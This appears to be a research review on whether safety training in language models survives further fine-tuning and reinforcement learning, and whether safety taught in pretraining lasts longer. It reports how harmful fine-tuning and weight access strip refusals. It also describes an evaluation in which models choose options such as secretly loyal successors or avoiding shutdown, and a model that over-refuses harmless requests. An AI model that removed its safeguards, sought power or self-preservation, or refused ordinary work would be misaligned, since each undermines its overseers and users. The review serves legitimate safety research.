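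Rebound was strongest in the largest of the Qwen models, whereas catastrophic overtraining appeared in the smaller OLMo model but not in the larger one. If both came from the same sensitivity, we might expect rebound to be strongest in small, heavily overtrained models. Rebound may therefore have a different cause, or larger models may learn the unsafe answers faster.

### The TinyLlama checkpoints

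Ji and colleagues ran the most direct test of pretraining length on TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They put checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens through the same two rounds of fine-tuning. On both the safety data and the film reviews, checkpoints with more pretraining declined faster at first and more slowly later. They conclude that rebound increases with the amount of pretraining data. They found the same trend in checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens, but tested those only on film reviews.

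All six checkpoints come from a single run, but they differ in learning rate and data repetition as well as token count. *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.00004, and a dataset of about 950 billion tokens that the model went through roughly three times. The table shows the learning rate this schedule implies at each checkpoint, along with the average score on seven common-sense tests as reported on the project's page (TinyLlama, 2023).

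| Pretraining tokens | Scheduled learning rate | Approximate passes through the data | Average test score | Rebound tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1T | 0.00040 | 0.1 | 46.1 | Film reviews |
| 0.5T | 0.00038 | 0.5 | 48.3 | Film reviews |
| 1.0T | 0.00031 | 1.1 | 50.2 | Film reviews |
| 2.0T | 0.00013 | 2.1 | 51.6 | Film reviews and safety |
| 2.5T | 0.00006 | 2.6 | 53.9 | Film reviews and safety |
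| 3.0T | 0.00004 | 3.2 | 53.0 | Film reviews and safety |

As the training budget grew from 2.0 to 3.0 trillion tokens, the scheduled learning rate fell by more than two thirds. This drop could explain the faster decline, since lowering the learning rate can make a model more sensitive even when the budget stays the same. The actual learning rates may also have differed from the schedule, because the team later found a fault in the scheduler.

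Repeated data makes the comparison harder to interpret. By 2.0 trillion tokens, the model had already been trained on the full dataset about twice, so further training added hardly any new text. If $k$ counts only distinct text, it was almost the same for all three checkpoints. The experiment therefore tests longer training on the same data, while the theory is about the size of the dataset.

The data also changed during the run. In one note, the TinyLlama team describe moving to new servers, rebuilding the training data and removing a line of code that had added too many end-of-text markers. They link the jump in test scores between 2.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens to a problem with the marker for the start of a text. Such changes could affect how a model begins and ends its replies, and therefore its safety scores.

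These faults affected the model's general ability. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues fixed them, revised the training plan and retrained the model, it averaged 53.6 after 2 trillion tokens, higher than the original did after 3 trillion.

The early checkpoints are in one way a better test, because the token budget grew tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion, while the scheduled learning rate fell by less than a quarter and little repetition was planned. The trend appears there too, so the learning rate is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the TinyLlama team reported that a fault had kept about 35% of the data from loading correctly before the 1-trillion-token checkpoint, and that the model may have seen some of the rest more than once. Sentiment in film reviews is also a poor substitute for safety.

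### Starting scores and random variation

Later checkpoints may also have started with higher safety scores, which would give them more points to lose. Suppose two models start at 95 and 85, and every 100 unsafe training examples halve the gap between each model's score and 20. After the first 100 examples, the first model has lost 37.5 points and the second has lost 32.5. The first appears to decline faster, although both have lost the same share of the gap.

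But this can't explain the whole TinyLlama pattern. Over the next 100 examples, the first model would still decline faster, losing 18.75 points to the second model's 16.25, whereas the later TinyLlama checkpoints declined more slowly after the initial drop. A real difference in speed would explain both the larger initial drop and the slower decline afterward. If the first model lost 70% of the gap every 100 examples, it would drop by 52.5 points and then by 15.75, which is less than the second model's 16.25.

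Even if later checkpoints do lose their safety training faster, this could have two causes. They might return to their pretrained behaviour more readily, or they might learn any new material faster, including unsafe answers. Researchers could tell these apart by training each checkpoint on unsafe answers first and safe ones second. Ji and colleagues ran this reversed test on models of different sizes but not on the TinyLlama checkpoints.

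Random variation is a further concern. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Safety scores changed, often substantially, with the number of passes over the data and with the randomness in generating answers. The shaded bands in Ji and colleagues' graphs show variation between different amounts of alignment data, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the same fine-tuning were repeated.

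The TinyLlama result is weak evidence that longer pretraining makes safety training less durable. The trend appeared in two sets of checkpoints and on two kinds of data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But only three checkpoints were tested on safety, and differences in their learning rates and data could have produced the result.

### Later tests of rebound

No known study has replicated the TinyLlama comparison. No known newer study varies pretraining length and then measures safety after further fine-tuning, although one may exist. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes close, but it varies the content of the pretraining data, not the amount.

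Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested rebound directly in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, with three runs per setting. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, no matter how long the safe training had lasted. This confirms that safety training is easy to reverse, but it doesn't match Ji and colleagues' finding that more safety training leads to a faster decline.

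The effect also worked in the other direction. When Huang and colleagues first trained models on misaligned answers, a few steps of training on harmless data removed most of the bad behaviour. A model can therefore quickly lose a recently learned behaviour, whether good or bad.

They explain rebound without using the size of the pretraining data. Let $p$ be the probability that a reply will turn out to be safe. Let $a_i$ be the probability of each possible next token in safe replies, and $b_i$ the same for unsafe ones. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at one position is

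$$-p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2.$$

A negative force pushes the model away from safe replies. Each sum is large when the replies nearly always continue in the same way and small when they vary. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are safe, and its unsafe replies have ten equally likely openings, which makes the second sum 0.1. If its safe replies have two equally likely openings, the first sum is 0.5 and the force is $-0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.44$. If they have five, the first sum is 0.2 and the force is only $-0.17$.

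Huang and colleagues varied the safety data, from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower data lost safety faster when later trained on either unsafe data or harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers compared models at equal safety levels, so a higher starting score can't explain the difference.

Longer pretraining could still matter under this theory if it made a model's refusals more uniform, but nobody has tested this. A developer could counter uniform refusals by using more varied ones, however long the model was pretrained.

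Huang and colleagues also found that reversing safety training doesn't fully erase it. They trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models were about as safe as at the start, and then trained them on safe answers again. Models with more safety training in the first round relearned it faster. Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which ten safety examples restored refusals, left open whether the quick recovery came from pretraining or from the earlier safety training. Pretraining alone can't explain why a longer first round sped up relearning in Huang and colleagues' models, so some of what those models retained must have come from the safety training.

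Bach and colleagues' measurements also suggest that models return only part of the way to their pretrained behavior. After fine-tuning on harmless examples with medium gradients, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the pretrained model and 0.06 from the aligned one. With the largest gradients, the figures were 0.51 and 0.14, so Llama was still much closer to the aligned model. Qwen2.5-7B went further and ended up closer to the pretrained model (0.14) than to the aligned one (0.25).

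SmolLM3's existing checkpoints would allow a better test than TinyLlama's. SmolLM3's learning rate was constant for most of pretraining, so checkpoints from that phase differ much less in the ways that confound the TinyLlama comparison. Researchers could train several of these checkpoints to the same refusal rate, then fine-tune one copy of each on harmless data and another on unsafe data, repeating each run. If the later checkpoints still lost their refusals faster, the learning rate could not be the reason.

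## Do the results hold for large models and for reinforcement learning?

Most of the experiments on pretraining length used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a single round of supervised fine-tuning. Leading developers train much larger models and add long runs of reinforcement learning. The limited evidence on model size is mixed. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no decline with longer pretraining, and the plasticity law predicts that larger models can train on more tokens before their learning slows. But larger Qwen models initially moved back towards unsafe answers faster than smaller ones. No developer is known to have published a comparison of safety training across base models that differ only in size or pretraining budget.

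### Forgetting in released models

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of public models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of further training. It tracked individual questions because an average score can hide losses. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly both before and after post-training, even though 12 correct answers have become wrong and 12 wrong ones have become correct.

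Some of those 12 may have been lucky guesses. For questions with $m$ options, Harmon and colleagues subtract

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{m-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model got right by luck, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. In the example this is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$, which leaves 9% as forgetting.

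This correction may be too small, because a model that made a new guess each time would lose 7.5 of its 10 lucky answers, not 3. But models seem to repeat most of their answers. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that barely changed during its reinforcement learning, shows only 1.3% forgetting.

The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions. The safety columns are blank where the starting point was a base model because Harmon and colleagues compared safety only between instruction-tuned models.

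| Model after training | Starting point | Forgotten | Newly correct | Safety: forgotten | Safety: newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 3B | Base | 8.5 | 10.5 | | |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | Base | 6.7 | 8.2 | | |
| QwQ-32B | Base | 5.4 | 10.3 | | |
| s1.1 7B | Instruction-tuned | 7.7 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| s1.1 32B | Instruction-tuned | 3.9 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| OpenThinker 7B | Instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
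| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | Instruction-tuned | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Harmon and colleagues count forgetting below 10% as low, and most of the common training recipes stayed near or below that level. Laboratory studies of models trained on one task after another often report far more forgetting. The heaviest losses came from narrow training, with two mathematics models forgetting over 20%. Some of these losses occurred because models didn't answer in the requested format. For instance, models trained on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program.

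Larger models usually forgot less. The s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters forgot 7.7%, 5.3% and 3.9% respectively. However, if Alibaba pretrained every size of Qwen2.5 on the same amount of text, as it did for Qwen3, the larger models also had fewer tokens per parameter. They could have forgotten less because they were larger or because they were less overtrained.

Qwen2.5-Coder is Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mainly on code, so comparing the two in these results gives some evidence about pretraining length. Instruction tuning made the Coder models forget more than the ordinary ones at every size. At 3 billion parameters they forgot 13.0%, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary model, and at 32 billion they forgot 8.4%, compared with 6.7%. This is consistent with extra pretraining making models more sensitive, but the evidence is weak because the Coder models also received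 different pretraining text and probably different instruction data.

The safety results need more caution than the others because they come from questions about ethics, law, truthfulness and safety with fixed answer options. A model can keep answering such questions correctly and still stop refusing harmful requests, as the routing account of safety loss would predict. The results therefore show that large models keep most of what they know about safety, but they don't measure whether the models still refuse harmful requests.

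### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

Most reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just produced. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on the others, which included a test of resistance to jailbreaks and a test of refusing harmful prompts. A negative drop means that average accuracy on the other tasks rose.

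| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

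Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it changed little in most cases, so the penalty doesn't seem to explain the difference. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers with one another also forgot little, though they learned less. Supervised fine-tuning avoided most of the forgetting too when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when it generated them only once, before training began. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own recent answers is what limits forgetting.

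Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far training moves a model's answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer scales both up in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.69.$$

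Supervised examples that always use the second answer push its probability towards 1, so the divergence approaches $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$. Both models are now always right, but the supervised one has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model.

They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. In a small image classifier, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from where training ends up, not from the algorithm. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the divergence explained 71%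 of the variation.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, using another model's answers moved it three times as far as using its own initial answers, but caused slightly less forgetting. In their simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already produced.

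The style of the training examples may also contribute. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* proves, for a very simple classifier, that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also fits the examples' style. Similarly, Bach and colleagues found that examples unlike the model's usual way of answering damaged safety the most.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

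Supervised fine-tuning may look worse than it is because researchers chose settings that favour the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with these gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. On general knowledge with Llama 3.1 8B, where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, supervised fine-tuning with better settings matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere.

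On-policy training still had an advantage on one harder task. On questions from the American bar exam, ordinary supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while an on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The on-policy method also worked across a wider range of learning rates. The findings were similar at 14 billion parameters, so careful settings were still necessary when the model was twice as large.

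These results also help explain why Harmon and colleagues found almost no difference between supervised and reinforcement training. They compared finished models, whose developers had presumably tuned the settings. The models also differed in data and starting point.

Joshi and colleagues included jailbreak resistance and refusal among the earlier abilities. Most of the forgetting appeared in tests where the model must write an answer, including the jailbreak and refusal tests, while scores on fixed-option tests stayed fairly stable. The fixed-option safety questions that Harmon and colleagues used may therefore miss much of the damage.

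*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* studies safety more directly and concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards maintains safety guardrails. A customer who fine-tunes this way may weaken a model's refusals less than one who trains on written examples. None of the results in this comparison come from models with different pretraining budgets.

### Does staying close make safety training shallower?

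Staying close to the starting model is an advantage when a safe model is trained on mathematics, but it could be a disadvantage when the training is meant to make the model safe. Safety training that stays close will tend to look shallow by Qi and colleagues' measure of depth, because that measure is a KL divergence from the base model.

Refusal training may need to change a model very little, according to a rough calculation. Base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' test requests harmfully, so 31.4% of its replies were safe. If that share were the same for every request, the closest model that always replies safely would diverge from the base model by $\ln(1/0.314) = 1.16$, summed over the whole reply. The opening words could account for nearly all of this divergence, because the base model already continues an apology as a refusal.

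This is an inference from the theory, and the result depends on what developers reward. The *SAVeR²* results showed that reinforcement learning can produce deep changes when the task requires them.

There is some evidence that safety lasts longer when training lets the model drift further from its starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a reinforcement learning method that looks for flat solutions, where the safety reward stays high even if the model later changes. The method better preserved the safety of Mistral and Qwen models when they were fine-tuned on Alpaca. Weakening the penalty for drift let it find flatter solutions, which held up better under later fine-tuning. Keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point may therefore protect general ability but make safety less durable.

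Measurements of the weights are less consistent. *The Path Not Taken* reports that reinforcement learning left the main directions in the weight matrices nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially. One comparison used two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with equal mathematical performance. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds the same contrast in models' internal features. But *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports that singular values changed negligibly after either method. Singular values measure the strength of each direction in a weight matrix, not where it points, so the findings only partly conflict.

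The size of a weight change doesn't reliably predict how much a model's behaviour will change. Harmon and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models trained from the same starting point. OpenThinker's weights had changed by 1.8% and OpenThinker3's by about 20%, yet OpenThinker forgot more (12.6% against 8.4%). Joshi and colleagues likewise couldn't tell harmful settings from harmless ones by the size of the weight change.

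Much of the evidence on longer pretraining comes from experiments with random noise or supervised fine-tuning, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* proposes that reinforcement learning updates tend towards directions in which the loss curves little. If so, a heavily overtrained model might forget little during reinforcement learning even if its loss curves sharply in other directions. Nobody has tested this by applying the same reinforcement learning to models with different pretraining budgets and measuring forgetting.

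### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

The closest experiment measured learning instead of forgetting. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning on math problems to checkpoints along the way. At 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the problems in a standard grade-school math test, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%.

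That figure comes from the best of four runs. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others didn't improve at all, even when their training rewards looked identical. After about 10 billion tokens, the results were stable. Reinforcement learning alone then beat supervised fine-tuning on single attempts at these problems and matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On harder, competition-style problems, it added 5 to 10 points but never matched either method.

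In reinforcement learning, a model can learn from its own answers only if some of them earn a reward. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* similarly argues that pretraining supplies the basic skills that post-training can combine and extend. More pretraining therefore helps at first, which fits the earlier finding that models pretrained on more tokens improve faster during reinforcement learning.

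The longest run here used 50 tokens per parameter, about 2.5 times the compute-optimal ratio, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. The experiment therefore can't show what happens in heavily overtrained models, and it didn't test safety. Models might be able to learn refusals even earlier than mathematics, since the reward can reinforce safe replies as long as the base model occasionally produces them.

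### How much computing goes into post-training?

Developers have moved much of their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training. In mid-2025, however, SemiAnalysis' *Distillation is better than RL for small models* described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

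Public figures for 2026 are scarce. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, reports that the coding company Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. It also reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more computation than pretraining that model. To Digital Applied's knowledge, no other leading coding developer has published such a multiple for a specific model.

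This growth may slow. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when a model answers. Recent increases were feasible because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that such estimates rest on limited data.

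Computation is also a poor measure of how much post-training changes a model. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate answers, many of which teach the model little. A developer could use as much computation for post-training as for pretraining and still change the model only slightly.

The order of training may matter more for safety than the total amount. If developers teach refusals early in post-training and then run much longer reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, the later training could weaken the refusals. In Olmo 3, however, the safety score rose during reinforcement learning that included no safety prompts. This is only one family of models, and its developers did not repeat the test with a shorter pretraining run.

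## Does safety behaviour taught during pretraining last longer?

Ji and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. If they are right, developers could teach safe behaviour during pretraining so that any later drift back would be towards safety. Several teams have tried this, and their models often keep more safe behaviour after later training. But most of these models were also trained on far more safety data than the models they were compared with, so the gain may come from the amount of data instead of its timing.

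The idea of teaching safety during pretraining goes back at least to 2023, when Korbak and colleagues pretrained small models on text labelled with human preference scores. A model trained this way learns what well-scored and badly scored text looks like, and a user can then ask for the well-scored kind. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Korbak's models produced less toxic text than fine-tuned ones, at a size of about 100 million parameters.

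Later projects have tried to teach models different things, which models can lose in different ways. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge becomes dangerous only if someone supplies that knowledge. A model that habitually refuses harmful requests can lose the habit while keeping the knowledge it needs to comply. A model might also have something like values, meaning a tendency to choose well in situations its refusal training never covered. Further training could change those choices without affecting its refusals.

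### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini and colleagues tried to build refusal habits into a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Another language model rewrote the mildly harmful text (scores 1 to 3) to explain the risks and context. It turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The researchers used the worst text (scores 4 and 5) to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages.

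All the models then went through nearly the same post-training, which included ordinary safety data, and all had low attack success rates afterwards. The differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text (score 0) | 43.8% |
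| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model's safety less durable. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any.

Some of the protection in the last row depends on whoever runs the model. The tags work together with a special way of generating text, which repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning tag. *Beyond Safe Data* describes the tags as much less effective without this method, and a person who downloads the weights can generate text in the usual way instead.

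Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. Attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%. They conclude that the tags have to be in the pretraining data. But the model with the 8% attack success rate was also pretrained on the rewritten text, refusals and ethics articles, which lowered the rate to 20.0% even without tags. The difference between 30% and 8% therefore overstates the effect of when the tags were added.

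Mathematics problems are also a mild test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a filtered model from the same project on 3,900 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Versions of this model resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better than versions of the unfiltered one, and were much easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of harmful examples. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the project's released model gave harmful answers to over 75% of requests after fine-tuning on harmful data, and to over 60% even with the special generation method.

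Some of the released model's safety may also come from refusing too much, since a model that refuses more of everything will have a lower attack success rate even if it is no better at recognising harm. Maini and colleagues found no excessive refusal of harmless requests about sensitive topics. But *Beyond Safe Data* describes the model refusing to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and an advertisement for nappies.

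### Teaching a model to check its own text

*Beyond Safe Data* tests a different behaviour, stopping when the output becomes harmful. Its method divides each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words. A small safety classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe" and names the type of harm in unsafe ones, and this verdict is inserted after the segment. The training text ends after an unsafe segment, so the model learns to stop writing once it has labelled its own output "Unsafe". The post-training examples contain the same kind of verdicts.

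The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and compared four versions. In one test, they started each reply with the first few words of a harmful answer and counted how often the model continued harmfully.

| Stages with safety reflections | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

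The second row is strong evidence that what a model learns in pretraining does not always last. Before post-training, the base model trained with reflections gave harmful completions to 2.9% of test prompts, compared with 9.9% for a model trained without them. The safer behaviour lasted only when post-training reinforced it, and the advantage was gone after ordinary post-training without reflections, at least on this test.

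The model that learned reflections in both pretraining and post-training also kept the habit better when later fine-tuned on harmful answers, which quickly erased it in the model that learned it only in post-training. After this harmful fine-tuning, the model trained on reflections in both stages had an attack success rate of 7%. Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics did little damage to the habit in either model.

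However, that result depends on a company controlling the fine-tuning service. The researchers mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the customer's data and started every reply with the marker that opens a reflection, which prompted the model to check itself. Without these two measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Reflections in pretraining therefore offer little protection against someone determined to remove them from a model whose weights anyone can download.

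The models also saw different numbers of verdicts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. If 100 words take about 130 tokens, 100 billion tokens of pretraining text would contain more than 700 million verdicts. The model that learned reflections only in post-training saw a tiny fraction of that, and no version saw the same number in a different order. The larger number seems to have helped the model recognise harm. It detected 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the post-training-only model. That gap narrowed in larger models, which probably need fewer examples to learn the same distinction.

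### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats at all. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. In a milder version, they used a classifier to restore some of the harmless documents in the later part of training. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training the same.

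The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on scientific papers about such threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

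Filtering is durable because fine-tuning has to teach the missing facts from the beginning, whereas it can quickly restore a habit when the model still has the abilities behind it. If the removed documents were of average length, the stricter filter took out about 42 billion tokens in the main stage alone. The attack put back 300 million, or about 0.7% of that, although much of the removed text was probably harmless biology.

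Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is still not a high barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the lack of good data to be a greater obstacle, since the benchmark and papers they used, together with related datasets, cost over $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models still answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

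Filtering can also fail if the model can work out the missing facts from what remains. *Beyond Safe Data* shows this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. The researchers kept statements that a certain drug causes heart failure, for example, because a doctor needs to know this, but removed every statement that answered the question of which drug to use to cause it. After further fine-tuning on harmless questions, the model still answered 43.2% of these harmful requests. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the figure close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

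O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering training text works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of that text, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. A model needs no special facts to comply with a harmful request. Their conclusion fits Maini and colleagues' experiments, where the model trained only on the safest text lost its refusals fastest.

### Text about well-behaved AI

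The closest anyone has come to teaching values in this way is to change the text about AI in a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that stories and articles about misbehaving AI systems might lead a model to misbehave in similar ways. They generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for models of the same size and general design as O'Brien and colleagues'.

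The researchers tested the models by describing situations and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The bad option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before and after the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

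| Documents added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, last 1% of pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout pretraining | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, last 1% of pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining made the base model's rate of bad choices 35.5 percentage points lower than that of a model trained without them. Post-training narrowed this gap by about 39%, to 21.7 points. Most of the narrowing came from the model without the documents, whose rate fell by 9.8 points, while the other model's rate rose by only 4 points. Tice and colleagues attribute this rise to the post-training safety data, which covered misuse and toxicity but not power-seeking or deception.

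After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining made bad choices 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model with no added documents. This is hard to explain if behaviour from pretraining simply persists. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which resembles Maini and colleagues' finding that models need some contact with harmful text. But when the same kind of documents came at the very end of pretraining, the bad behaviour did outlast post-training.

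It is debatable whether the good choices reflect values. The researchers wrote the added documents around the situations in many of their test questions, so the model could have learned what an AI is supposed to answer in each one. To check this, they kept 1,503 questions separate, and the improvement on these was almost as large. After post-training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly on 9.6% of them, compared with 29.2% for the model without those documents. The improvement therefore carried over to new situations, but these were of a similar kind and used the same two-option format. On a personality test covering traits such as manipulativeness, post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

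We know less about what happens after release. Tice and colleagues report that the effect survived further fine-tuning on harmless data but did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning.

Other models reach similar scores without alignment documents. The Allen Institute's post-trained OLMo 3 7B made bad choices 15.2% of the time on the same test, close to the best result in the table. It had about ten times as much pretraining and more thorough post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison which was responsible. Still, the result suggests that alignment documents might add less to a model that already has thorough post-training.

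### Timing or amount?

None of the safety comparisons held the total amount of safety data fixed while moving it from post-training to pretraining. Maini and colleagues gave all their models the usual safety data in post-training, and also gave some of them a large amount of extra safety text in pretraining. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, more than the roughly 4 billion tokens in their entire supervised fine-tuning stage. These experiments show that adding safety data to pretraining can help, but a developer might get some of the same benefit by adding the same amount to post-training.

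In one comparison, Tice and colleagues kept the amount equal, though both placements were late. They spread 500 million tokens of positive documents over midtraining, the last 9% of the base model's training, or concentrated them in the final 1%. After post-training, the model made bad choices 24.2% of the time with the earlier placement and 15.2% with the later one, so teaching the behaviour earlier did not make it last better in this case. The later placement also came within two percentage points of the model that had read eleven times as many documents throughout pretraining, so the amount alone doesn't explain the results either.

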